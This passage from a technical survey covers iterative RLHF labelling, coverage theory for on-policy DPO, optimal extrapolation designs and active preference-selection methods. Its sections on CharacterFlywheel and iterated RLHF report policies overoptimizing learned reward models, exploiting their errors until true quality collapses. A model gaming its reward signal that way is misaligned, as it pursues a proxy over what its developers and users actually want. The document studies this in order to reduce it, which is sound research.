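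*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of labelling in rounds. It describes 15 versions of a Meta model that lets users talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, Meta deployed a model, collected rankings from trained annotators and signals from users, retrained the reward models and updated the chat model. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement.

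The exception was version 12. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%, and one of the two engagement measures fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too far in one round. They now keep a new version's win rate under the reward model below 65%, and ideally at 60%. The half-standard-deviation steps in the normal example correspond to 64%, just under that limit. One failed release is weak evidence for an exact threshold, but it suggests how small a safe step might be.

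The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as an ongoing process that is rarely a single pass. But some teams never collect new comparisons. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) samples responses from the current policy and scores them with an existing open reward model. The comparisons used to train that reward model did not come from the current policy, so nothing corrects the reward model when the policy moves beyond its data. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many new projects use AI feedback or ready-made reward models to avoid collecting human data, and that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown.

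*Chasing the Tail* (2025) tests whether labelling a stronger model's responses can replace labelling the policy's own in rounds, using Qwen3-8B-Base as the starting policy and GPT-4.1 as the labeller. The final policy had a win rate of 26.8% when the reward model was trained on the starting policy's own pairs, and 22.4% when it was trained on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not improve results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Good responses from another model are apparently a poor guide to what this policy will produce after optimization. The experiment covers only one round, so it does not show how much further rounds would add.

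### Why each batch improves coverage for the next

Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of rounds mathematically. They write phi(x, y) for a response's list of features, which has length at most 1, and consider policies of the form

pi_theta(y | x) proportional to pi_ref(y | x) exp(theta · phi(x, y)).

The target is the tilted policy for the true reward, with weights theta*. The theory uses these quantities:

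- r is the distance between a policy's weights and theta*.
- R is the largest length allowed for the weights. For rewards of a fixed size, it grows as 1/beta, so a larger R means more optimization.
- C(r) is the worst feature-level coverage of the target by any policy within distance r of it. A value of 1 is perfect coverage.
- C is short for C(R), the coverage that the starting policy might have in the worst case.

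The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward is linear in the features, that the target policy's responses vary in every feature direction, and that C(r) grows in a regular way with r. The algorithm is on-policy DPO, which uses only the latest batch in each update and keeps pi_ref as its reference throughout.

If a policy at distance r_k supplies n comparisons, then with high probability the next policy is at a distance of at most r_(k+1), where

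r_(k+1)^2 = A C(r_k) / n.

Here A combines factors such as the number of features. A smaller distance means better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and reduces the distance further. Suppose R = 4, coverage follows the worst-case bound C(r) = exp(2r), and each batch has A·C comparisons. The table gives the resulting bound on the distance from the target, treating A as constant.

| Batches labelled | In rounds | All from the starting policy |
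|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.58 |

By this formula, a developer who samples only from the starting policy needs about 2,700 batches to match three rounds. After the third round, better coverage helps little. The distance levels off near sqrt(A/n), and further improvement requires larger batches.

Kim and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid the slow rate if all its labels come from the starting policy. In one version of their construction, the starting policy produces a single response most of the time, while the target spreads its probability almost evenly over many responses. Most labelled pairs contain the common response twice, so the labels give little information about the others, and any estimate has an error of at least order sqrt(C/n).

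To get within a distance eps of the target, the required numbers of comparisons grow as

offline: C / eps^2

in rounds: C log(R/eps) + R^2 / eps^2.

The second formula leaves out logarithmic factors, and both leave out the number of features. With C = 10,000, R = 4 and eps = 0.1, they give 1,000,000 and about 38,500. When labels come from the starting policy, poor coverage multiplies the number needed for precision, whereas in rounds it adds a separate number of labels about once per round. Kim and colleagues show that if coverage improves fast enough, the batches can shrink from round to round before a final batch that provides precision, so it makes sense to collect more labels at the beginning and the end than in between.

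The theorem is less helpful when the starting policy is very far from the target, because the first batch must still contain on the order of C comparisons, and C can be exponential in R. If good responses are too rare to appear in that batch, the labels provide no signal for improving the policy. At the other extreme, labelling in rounds has no benefit when coverage is already perfect, as in the normal example with a reward that is linear in one known feature.

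The constants are also very large. With ten features and beta = 1/R, the theorem's explicit factors make each batch more than 280,000 times C. The result is useful for comparing how the two costs grow, but not for setting a labelling budget.

The size of the advantage also depends on what developers want to learn. The formulas above concern the whole target policy, including the probabilities of mediocre responses. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, asks only that the reward model pick the right top response. Labels on the starting policy's responses are enough for this goal, and the number needed grows only as log(1/eps), where eps is the expected loss of reward from a wrong pick. The proof requires the best response to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. The growth rate also omits a constant that can be large, since samples from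 pi_ref do little to distinguish two reward functions that differ only on rare responses.

### Experiments with on-policy DPO

Kim and colleagues tested their predictions on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, in place of human labellers, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. For on-policy DPO, they sampled and labelled two new responses to every prompt in each of five rounds. The offline baseline trained for five passes on the pairs from the first round. Over five repetitions of the experiment, on-policy DPO improved strongly, while the baseline levelled off early and then deteriorated.

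They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, again using a reward model to label the data. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32.0% | 31.4% |
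| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |

Labelling in rounds outperforms the baseline in both experiments, but it also uses more labels, because each round adds a new set while the baseline reuses an old one. A fair test would give the baseline the same number of new labelled pairs, sampled from the starting policy. Without that test, the experiments are consistent with the theorem but do not measure how much of the gain comes from better coverage.

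REBEL, which trains the policy to match differences in reward, uses the latest policy as its reference, so its tilts accumulate. Kim and colleagues predicted that the policy would eventually concentrate on a single response per prompt. REBEL's length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrects for the tilt already applied was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. The differences are small, but they suggest that developers who build on the latest policy should keep track of the total tilt.

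### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how overoptimization changes over several rounds. They used a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each of four rounds, they labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, fitted a 70-million-parameter reward model and trained the policy with PPO. The KL penalty was very weak (beta = 0.0001), so the policy could move hundreds of nats from its starting point. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

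They varied three parts of the procedure:

| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Latest batch; all batches pooled; a fixed-size sample from all batches | Pooling was best |
| Reward to optimize | Latest reward model; an ensemble of all of them; one model with their averaged weights | Similar with small reward models |
| Start of policy training | Latest policy; a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point; the original starting policy | The original starting policy was most reliable |

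In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL under all three ways of combining comparisons, at least when each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

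Policies that had already overoptimized were hard to correct. When each round continued from the latest policy, the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The policy's responses had become so uniform that a better reward model had little to select from. Blending helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Both blending and ensembles worked better with a reward model of 160 million parameters. A developer who labels in rounds therefore still needs to limit optimization in each round or restart from the original policy.

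Pooling helps at least partly because it gives the reward model more data. The pooled reward model had 1,000 comparisons in the first round and 4,000 by the fourth. Gao and colleagues found in a similar setting that reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000, so the extra data alone could explain much of the improvement. The experiment did not include the control needed to test this, a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy.

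The reward models trained only on the latest batch give better evidence about where to label. They had the same number of comparisons as the first-round model, yet the policy no longer collapsed. This suggests that labelling the responses an earlier policy had exploited teaches the reward model to score them lower. It does not show that labelling in rounds takes fewer labels overall, because producing the last batch required labelling the three before it.

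### The costs of working in rounds

Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Comparing a language model's answers takes much more reading. The comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 averaged about 800 tokens, including earlier turns of the conversation. Comparisons may also become harder as the policy improves. Anthropic's final reward model matched 74% of labels on responses from its early models, but only 67% on responses from its later policies.

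Waiting for labels can be a bigger problem than paying for them. Lambert describes a typical small labelling contract as costing about $500,000 and delivering weekly batches over six weeks. Developers may have to discard much of the early data because of quality problems, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Labelling companies schedule their workers weeks ahead, so a team whose next policy is late cannot simply postpone the next batch and may end up buying comparisons between responses from a model it no longer trusts.

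Continuous labelling shortens the wait but makes the system more fragile. Ziegler and colleagues found that a bug in any component stopped the whole training process. By the time they identified an unreliable labeller, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. With batches, developers can check the labels before using them and debug the reward model separately.

Every round also repeats the training. The four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiment took about 35 hours on one A100 processor for each random seed, even with such small models. Pooling adds more training, because each new reward model trains on all previous batches as well as the new one. Ten equal rounds require 55 batches' worth of reward-model training instead of ten. Kim and colleagues propose cutting the rounds to two by drawing half of the comparisons from a distribution calculated before training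 begins.

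## How extrapolation designs choose measurements for a region outside the data

Statisticians use the theory of optimal design to calculate where to collect data before collecting any. Part of the theory deals with extrapolation, where a researcher can measure only inside one region but needs a prediction outside it. In accelerated life testing, a typical use, engineers run products under unusually high stress so that they fail quickly, then use the results to predict lifetimes under ordinary stress. The classical theory assumes direct numerical measurements instead of comparisons, and usually a single input, so its answers are exact and easy to check.

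### Prediction variance at a single point

Suppose a researcher wants to predict f(2) but can only take measurements between -1 and 1. They know that f is a cubic polynomial but don't know its four coefficients. Each of their n measurements returns f(x) plus independent noise with mean zero and variance sigma^2. A design is a list of points x_i with weights w_i, where w_i is the share of the n measurements taken at x_i.

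Four points determine a cubic. The researcher averages the measurements at each point, draws the cubic through the four averages and reads off its value at 2. The result is a weighted sum of the averages, with coefficients

l_i = product over j ≠ i of (2 - x_j)/(x_i - x_j).

The average at x_i has variance sigma^2/(n w_i), so

prediction variance = (sigma^2/n) × sum of l_i^2/w_i.

Broniatowski and Celant (2018), in *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs*, minimize this variance in two steps. They first fix the points and choose the weights. The sum is smallest when each w_i is proportional to |l_i|, and it then equals (sum of |l_i|)^2. They then choose the points that minimize the sum of |l_i|, a problem Paul Hoel and A. Levine solved in 1964. For a polynomial of degree m, the best points are the Chebyshev points, cos(k pi/m) for k = 0, 1, ..., m. The weights depend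 on the target, but the points are the same for every target outside the interval.

No other design has a lower variance, as the Chebyshev polynomial T(x) = 4x^3 - 3x shows. T stays between -1 and 1 on the interval, but T(2) = 26. Any unbiased prediction is a sum of averages with some coefficients c_i, and it must be correct on average when f is T, so the sum of c_i T(x_i) must be 26. Since no T(x_i) exceeds 1 in size, the sum of |c_i| is at least 26, and the variance is at least 26^2 sigma^2/n. The four Chebyshev points are where T equals 1 or -1, which lets the design reach this bound. Elfving's theorem, which Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2019) use in *Optimal designs for estimating individual coefficients in polynomial regression with no intercept*, generalizes this argument by showing that a design is optimal if some bounded function can serve the same purpose as T.

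### The cubic example

For a cubic, the Chebyshev points are -1, -1/2, 1/2 and 1. The coefficients l_i at x = 2 are -2.5, 6, -10 and 7.5, and their absolute values add up to 26. The optimal weights are therefore 5/52, 12/52, 20/52 and 15/52, and the variance is 676 sigma^2/n. Most of the measurements go to the side nearer the target, with the largest share at 1/2 rather than at the endpoint.

| Where the n measurements go | Variance at x = 2, in units of sigma^2/n |
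|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the whole interval | 2,187 |
| Four equally spaced points, equal weights | 1,034 |
| Four equally spaced points, best weights | 841 |
| Chebyshev points, best weights | 676 |
| All at x = 2 | 1 |

Compared with the equally spaced design, choosing the four points and their weights well reduces the variance of the prediction at x = 2 by about a third, while measuring at x = 2 itself reduces it by 99.9%.

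The penalty for extrapolating also grows quickly with distance and with the flexibility of the model. The best achievable variance for a cubic is T(x)^2, which is about 4 at x = 1.1, 81 at x = 1.5 and 9,801 at x = 3. At x = 2, the best achievable variance is 4 for a straight line, 49 for a quadratic, 676 for a cubic and 9,409 for a polynomial of degree four, and each further degree multiplies it by about 14.

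Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1965), in *On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs*, extended Hoel and Levine's result from polynomials to other Chebyshev systems, which are sets of k functions where no nonzero weighted sum crosses zero more than k - 1 times. Hoel (1966) gave a shorter proof in *A Simple Solution for Optimal Chebyshev Regression Extrapolation*. Such systems essentially require a single input, whereas a reward model uses many features of a response. Dette and colleagues note that finding the optimal design outside these systems is generally extremely difficult.

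A formula for the best design is hard to find, but a computer can find the design numerically if the researcher has a finite list of candidates. It looks for coefficients c_i that make the sum of c_i phi(x_i) equal phi at the target, where phi(x) is the list of features of candidate x, while keeping the sum of |c_i| as small as possible. This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, and the best weights are again proportional to |c_i|.

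### Averaging over a target distribution

An optimized policy produces many different responses, so what matters is the error over a distribution of targets. With M as the average of phi(x) phi(x)^T under the design, the variance at any x is (sigma^2/n) phi(x)^T M^(-1) phi(x). Averaging it over a target distribution q gives

average variance = (sigma^2/n) × trace(M^(-1) A),

where A is the average of phi(x) phi(x)^T under q. Wiens and Xu (2008), in *Robust prediction and extrapolation designs for misspecified generalized linear regression models*, use this criterion for a whole target region, with an added allowance for errors in the model. The feature-level coverage measure of Kim and colleagues, introduced earlier, compares similar matrices.

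The average variance depends mostly on the farthest targets. Suppose half of the targets are at x = 1.5 and half at x = 2.5. The best achievable variances there are 81 and 3,025, so no design can average below 1,553. The Chebyshev points with the weights for x = 2 average 1,567, less than 1% more, so misjudging the distance to the target hardly matters here. Misjudging the direction matters more, because the same design has a variance of 1,134 if the target is at x = -2, compared with 676 at x = 2.

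Choosing measurements for a distant target also reduces precision within the interval. The design for x = 2 has a variance of 10.4 at x = -1, where it takes few measurements. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance over the interval. Its variance never exceeds 4 within the interval but is 816 at x = 2.

### The error from an omitted term

All of these figures assume that f really is a cubic. Suppose instead that f contains an extra term c x^4, which the researcher leaves out of the model. The cubic drawn through four points then misses the true value at x = 2 by c times the product of the distances from 2 to the four points. For the Chebyshev points, this is

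3 × 2.5 × 1.5 × 1 × c = 11.25c.

The standard error is 26 sigma/sqrt(n), so it shrinks as n grows, but this bias stays the same. If c is a tenth of sigma, the bias and standard error are equal at about 530 measurements, and beyond that most of the error comes from the omitted term. The term is also hard to notice inside the interval, because the best-fitting cubic can match c x^4 there to within c/8.

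Adding the x^4 term to the model removes this bias but raises the variance to 9,409. If c is a tenth of sigma, the added term lowers the expected squared error only with more than about 6,900 measurements, and the model still leaves out any x^5 term.

Planning for a more flexible model than necessary also makes the extrapolation less precise. Dette and Wong (1996), in *Robust optimal extrapolation designs*, find that optimal extrapolation designs can lose 40% to 50% of their efficiency when the assumed degree is too high. The example shows a similar loss. If f turns out to be quadratic and the researcher fits a quadratic to data from the cubic design, the variance at x = 2 is 91, compared with 49 for a design made for a quadratic.

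### Robust extrapolation designs

Robust designs have higher variance in return for protection against a misspecified model. They differ in the kinds of misspecification they guard against, which strongly affects where they place measurements.

Peter Huber's 1975 approach limits how sharply the function can bend. *Robustness of Design* (Wiens, 2015) describes the problem as predicting f(-1) from measurements at positive values of x, when only a bound on one of f's higher derivatives is known. Huber looked for the design with the smallest worst-case squared error, and Mong-Na Lo Huang and William Studden later corrected his proof.

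In the cubic example, if the fourth derivative of f is at most 24c in size, the worst-case bias is again c times the product of the distances from the target to the measurement points, and f(x) = c x^4 attains it. Moving the measurements closer to the target therefore reduces the bias. With the Chebyshev points of the shorter interval from 0 to 1, which are 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1, the bias falls from 11.25c to about 4.4c, but the variance rises from 676 to 9,801. More data favours measuring closer to the target, even within the permitted region. If c is a tenth of sigma, for example, the closer points have a smaller worst-case squared error only with more than about 8,500 measurements.

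*Robust designs for one-point extrapolation* (Wiens and Xu, 2008) allows a different class of departures from the model. The average squared difference between the true function and the model over the measured region must be below a set limit, and a separate limit applies to the difference at the target. Such a departure can be very large at a few isolated points, so the worst-case error is unbounded for a design that measures only at a few points, as the Hoel-Levine design does. The robust designs therefore spread the measurements out, roughly replacing each optimal point with a cluster around it. The measurements are spread more evenly as the researcher gives bias more importance.

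Wiens and Xu compared practical versions of the designs for a quadratic model on [-1, 1], with a target at x = 1.5 and noise that increased toward both ends. The table gives their results for 20 measurements and one setting of the trade-off. The bias column gives the part of the worst-case bias that depends on the design, for departures from the model of a fixed total size at the measured points.

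| Design | Bias factor | Variance factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hoel-Levine | 2.28 | 20.1 |
| Robust | 1.05 | 33.6 |
| Evenly spaced | 1.41 | 66.9 |

The robust design cuts the bias factor by more than half but raises the variance by two-thirds. Both are still lower than with even spacing. In a wider comparison of straight-line and quadratic models, protecting against bias made the robust designs only 36% to 70% as efficient as the Hoel-Levine designs when the model was exactly right.

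*Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (Wiens, 2025) shows that researchers can set the trade-off between variance and bias directly. A design that minimizes a weighted sum of variance and worst-case squared bias has the smallest variance of any design whose worst-case bias is no larger. For a straight line measured at up to 40 evenly spaced points, putting half of the measurements at each end gives an integrated variance of 54 and a worst-case squared bias of 20, in standardized units. Dividing the measurements equally among all 40 points raises the variance to 80 and lowers the squared bias to 1. This example concerns prediction inside the measured region, where spreading out measurements is particularly effective.

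Spreading out the measurements gives less protection against a wrong model when the target lies outside the measured region. In the cubic example, measuring evenly over the whole interval leaves a bias of 12.7c from the omitted x^4 term, slightly more than the 11.25c left by the optimal points. In the theory of Wiens and Xu, the worst-case bias is the distortion of the fitted curve by departures from the assumed model inside the measured region, plus the departure at the target itself. The design can reduce the first part, even to zero, but has no effect on the second.

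The recommended designs can differ widely, as in a carcinogen experiment that Wiens describes in the handbook chapter. Researchers had 235 animals and doses from 1 to 500, and wanted to predict the response at a dose of 0.5 using an approximately cubic curve. A minimum-variance design assigned 63 animals to a dose of 1, 125 to 82.6, 35 to 342 and 12 to 500. Huber's approach, after rounding, assigned 232 animals to the lowest dose and the remaining three to two other doses, and three distinct doses are too few to fit a cubic. A robust design of the clustering type spread the animals over many doses.

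### When the target region is accessible

Engineers who cannot wait decades for a product to fail have to extrapolate. Wiens and Xu build this constraint into their paper on target regions by assuming that the target and the measured region do not overlap. Developers of language models, by contrast, extrapolate partly by choice, because they can label in rounds and so collect data from or near the target region.

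Measuring even partway to the target helps a great deal. If the researcher in the cubic example can measure up to x = 1.5, halfway from the old boundary to the target, the lowest achievable variance at x = 2 falls from 676 to 46, and the bias from the omitted term falls from 11.25c to 4.0c. Moving the points closer within the old interval reduced the bias by a similar amount but made the variance 14 times larger. A lightly optimized policy can supply this kind of intermediate data, so labeling in rounds can help even before the policy reaches the final target.

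The same calculation applies to a policy that moves 4 standard deviations, as in the normal example at beta = 0.25. Let x measure how detailed a response is, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy, and suppose each label measures quality directly with noise variance sigma^2. A cubic fitted to 50,000 labels from the starting policy predicts quality at x = 4 with a standard error of about 0.11 sigma. Collecting just 86 labels at x = 4 would give the same precision.

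The 50,000 labels may be inadequate if the model is even slightly wrong. An omitted term c x^4 causes an error of 163c at x = 4, so c = 0.00066 sigma makes the bias as large as the standard error. With that c, the true curve differs from the best-fitting cubic by at most 0.004 sigma within 2 standard deviations of the mean, where about 95% of the labels are. The labels at x = 4 would not have this bias.

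Those 86 labels would not be enough on their own to train a policy. They would establish the quality of responses at x = 4, but developers also need to know whether responses at x = 2 are better.

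## The case for choosing comparisons by optimal design

Labelling responses costs much more than generating them. A developer can sample 100 responses to a prompt, which gives 4,950 possible pairs, and pay for labels on only a handful. Advocates of optimal design want to calculate which pairs to label to learn the most about the responses the optimized policy will produce. The classical theory needs some adjustment first, because a label compares two responses instead of measuring one, and because how informative it is depends on the reward that developers are trying to learn.

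### What one comparison reveals

Suppose the true reward is theta · phi(x, y), where phi lists d known features of a response and theta holds their unknown weights. For a pair of responses, write z = phi(x, y1) - phi(x, y2) for the difference in features and u = theta · z for the reward gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, y1 wins with probability sigma(u). Let a be 1 if y1 wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the label is

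a log sigma(u) + (1 - a) log(1 - sigma(u)),

and its derivative with respect to theta is (a - sigma(u)) z. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about a parameter, is the average of this derivative times its own transpose. The variance of a is sigma(u)(1 - sigma(u)), which is also the slope of the sigmoid, sigma'(u). Therefore

information in one comparison = sigma'(u) z z^T.

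The information from independent comparisons adds up to a matrix H. With enough data, the estimate of any reward difference theta · v has a variance of about v^T H^(-1) v.

The responses in a useful pair should be close in quality but differ in their features, and Feng and colleagues point out that these two demands conflict. The slope of the logistic function is largest, at 0.25, when the responses are equally good. It falls to 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, where the result is almost certain. Two near-copies reveal almost nothing, however, because the difference in their features, z, is close to zero. Any feature that both responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, drops out of z, so comparisons cannot determine its weight, but the policy does not need that weight.

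With a single feature, the information is z^2 sigma'(theta z), which peaks when the reward gap is about 2.4 and the better response wins 92% of the time. In the normal example, where the reward itself is the feature and theta = 1, the best pairs are 2.4 standard deviations apart and provide 0.44 units of information. A random pair from the starting policy provides 0.20 on average, so even a perfect design would only slightly more than double the information per label. The potential gain is larger with many features, because random pairs may differ very little in some of them.

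The best feature difference is 2.4/theta, so a designer has to know theta to find it. Someone who plans for theta = 1 when the truth is 3 will choose pairs with a reward gap of 7.2, each with only 9% of the information available from the best pair. *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns picking the best of several policies, concludes that there is generally no closed formula for the best allocation under the Bradley-Terry model with linear features. The usual solution is to start with a rough estimate, which a pilot reward model can provide for comparisons. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the same problem when they infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Their method first cycles through all the available environments, then uses the resulting estimate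 to select the most informative ones.

### Worst-case error and error averaged over the target

A worst-case design minimizes the largest value of v^T H^(-1) v over all differences v between candidate responses. If the slope is ignored, a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the smallest achievable maximum for n comparisons is exactly d/n, however many candidates there are. This design requires no guess about the target region, but it uses labels on responses that the optimized policy may almost never produce.

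A target-averaged design starts from the loss that errors cause. By the derivation of the tilted policy, any policy pi falls short of the ideal one, pi*, by exactly beta KL(pi || pi*) on the KL-regularized objective. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) uses this identity to show that small reward errors have only a second-order effect on the loss. If the estimated weights are off by a small vector h, the shortfall is about h^T C h/(2 beta), where C is the covariance of the features under the tilted policy, averaged over prompts. Halving the error thus cuts the loss by three quarters. Averaging over the estimation error gives

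expected loss = trace(C H^(-1)) / (2 beta), approximately.

The two criteria can lead to very different allocations. Suppose there are two features, and each comparison isolates a unit difference in one of them, with the same slope. Under the tilted policy, the first feature is expected to have variance 1 and the second variance 0.01. The table gives trace(C H^(-1)), up to a constant, for three ways of dividing the labels.

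| Labels on first and second feature | Loss if the expected variances are right | Loss if both variances are really 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (worst-case design) | 2.02 | 4.0 |
| 10 to 1 (target-averaged design) | 1.21 | 12.1 |
| 100 to 1 (in proportion to variance) | 2.02 | 102 |

The target-averaged design reduces the loss by 40% if the designer predicted the target correctly, but triples it if the second feature matters as much as the first.

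Some designs have a different purpose. The criterion in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) divides the uncertainty about a pair by its reward gap, so it favours pairs whose order is hard to establish. This makes sense if the goal is to rank every pair correctly, but their order matters less for a tilted policy, which loses little by confusing two responses of nearly equal reward.

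### Two worst-case methods

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) proposes ODPO, which selects all the comparisons before anyone labels them. From a pool of prompts and responses, it computes the feature difference for every pair of responses to the same prompt. It then uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard iterative method, to find weights that nearly minimize the largest variance. Developers send each pair to labellers a number of times proportional to its weight, then fit the reward model once.

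ODPO doesn't need a pilot reward model because it assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the feature vectors and the weight vector have length at most 1. No reward gap can then exceed 2, so the slope always lies between 0.105 and 0.25, and ignoring it never makes the design much worse. Scheid and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, picking the response with the highest estimated reward loses at most an amount of order d/sqrt(n) on any prompt, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

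The two bounds match only in rate. With 100 features and 50,000 comparisons, the upper bound on the expected loss is about 38, even though rewards can differ by at most 2, and the lower bound is 0.0008. The guarantee also covers only responses in the pool. Under a linear reward, tripling a feature difference from the pool multiplies the variance of the estimated reward difference by nine. Scheid and colleagues prove that if candidates arrive one prompt at a time and may be chosen adversarially, no selection rule can guarantee that the loss shrinks at all.

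*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) takes the slope into account by updating the design after every label. Its algorithm, APO, fits theta to the labels so far, uses that estimate to compute the information matrix, and then searches all prompts and pairs for the one whose reward gap is most uncertain. APO's loss on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to d sqrt(kappa/n), apart from logarithmic factors and the bound on the size of theta, where kappa is one divided by the smallest possible slope. The number of labels needed therefore grows with kappa, which is about 10 if gaps never exceed 2, but about 3,000 if they can reach 8.

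Das and colleagues also argue that choosing prompts at random can fail badly. In their example, all but one of N prompts provide information about only the first feature, while the remaining prompt depends mostly on the second. With a million prompts and 1,000 labels, there is at least a 99.8% chance that random sampling misses the remaining prompt and the fitted model gets it wrong, losing 13.8 units of reward on that prompt. This is a failure by the worst-case measure, but the loss averaged over all million prompts is about 0.00001, so the example gives a developer who cares about average quality no reason to avoid random prompts.

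Their experiments are more encouraging. With GPT-2 and film reviews, a reward model trained on the 5% of 5,000 comparisons that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In a second test, with Gemma-2B and Anthropic's dialogue data, the policy trained with APO's reward model beat the one trained with random selection 60% of the time. However, the researchers filled the second training set with close comparisons so that careful selection would matter. The practical version of APO also drops the slope from the information matrix to save computation, so the experiments do not test that part of the theory.

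### Combining a design with the current policy

Kim and colleagues use a worst-case design to shorten the process of labelling in rounds. They construct what they call a preferential G-optimal design before training begins:

1. For each prompt, find the distribution over responses that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response, relative to the average response under that distribution.
2. Subtract this average from the features of every response to the prompt.
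3. Find a worst-case design for these centred features across all prompts and responses together, and keep only the share of labels it gives each prompt.
4. Draw prompts according to these shares, and draw two responses to each from the distribution found in step 1.

The third step alone would not suffice because it might put all of a prompt's weight on one response, and comparing that response with itself gives no information. Because the parts are recombined, Kim and colleagues can only guarantee a largest squared uncertainty of d^2, compared with the d that a worst-case design achieves for direct measurements. They leave open whether a better choice of prompts would remove the extra factor of d.

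In each of two rounds, half of the sampling comes from this design and half from the current policy. The design's half of the first batch makes the estimate fairly accurate in every feature direction, so the next policy covers the target well. The current policy's half of the second batch then provides accuracy where the target policy needs it. To bring the error in the weights, measured by its effect under the target policy, below eps, each round needs on the order of

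d R^2 / eps^2

comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors. R is again the largest length allowed for the weights. The coverage C, which sets the minimum batch size for ordinary on-policy DPO, has disappeared from the formula. An earlier exploration method with similar batch sizes needed on the order of d rounds.

The theorem requires eps to be no larger than about 1/d, so its smallest batch is of order d^3 R^2. With R = 4 and constants ignored, that is 16,000 comparisons for ten features but 16 million for a hundred. Step 1 also requires a lot of computation, because it solves a separate design problem for every prompt (about 33,000 of them for InstructGPT), and in principle each problem ranges over every possible response. Kim and colleagues hope that additional structure in the features might remove the need to solve them all. A developer could restrict each problem to a pool of sampled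 responses, but the guarantee would then depend on what the pool contains. Kim and colleagues did not use the design in their experiments with on-policy DPO.

### PILAF: one response pushed forward and one pulled back

PILAF, a method from Feng and colleagues, changes only how the model generates responses and avoids computing an information matrix. Half the time, it samples both responses from the current policy pi. The other half, it samples one from a policy pi_plus, which is further from the starting policy than pi, and one from pi_minus, which is closer to it.

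The definitions use the reward that DPO attributes to the current policy, r = beta log(pi/pi_ref). PILAF tilts the current policy by this reward in both directions:

pi_plus ∝ pi exp(r) = pi (pi/pi_ref)^beta = pi^(1+beta) pi_ref^(-beta)

pi_minus ∝ pi exp(-r) = pi^(1-beta) pi_ref^beta.

In practice, the model applies the rule one token at a time, which only approximates tilting the whole response. If h and h_ref are the two models' logits (the scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities), pi_plus uses (1 + beta) h - beta h_ref and pi_minus uses (1 - beta) h + beta h_ref.

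In the normal example, suppose the current policy is the exact tilted policy at beta = 0.25, which has a mean reward of 4. Then pi_plus has a mean reward of 5 and pi_minus has a mean reward of 3. The average gap of 2 is close to the most informative gap, 2.4. When PILAF uses the two kinds of pairs equally often, its comparisons give on average about 23% more information about the weight than comparisons of two responses from the current policy.

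The gradient-alignment theorem explains why the method tilts by exactly this amount. For a pair with an estimated gap u, the gradient of the DPO loss contains the factor sigma(true gap) - sigma(u). When the estimate is nearly right, this is about sigma'(u) × (true gap - u). The gradient of the true objective contains only (true gap - u). Ordinary training therefore gives too little weight to correcting the gaps that the model believes are large. The theoretical version of PILAF sets the chance of using the tilted policies so that a pair appears with probability proportional to

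pi(y1) pi(y2) [2 + exp(u) + exp(-u)] = pi(y1) pi(y2) / sigma'(u).

The extra factor cancels the slope, so each step that reduces the DPO loss also improves the true objective in the steepest direction, apart from an error that is second-order in the difference between the true and estimated gaps. The practical version replaces this calculated probability with 1/2.

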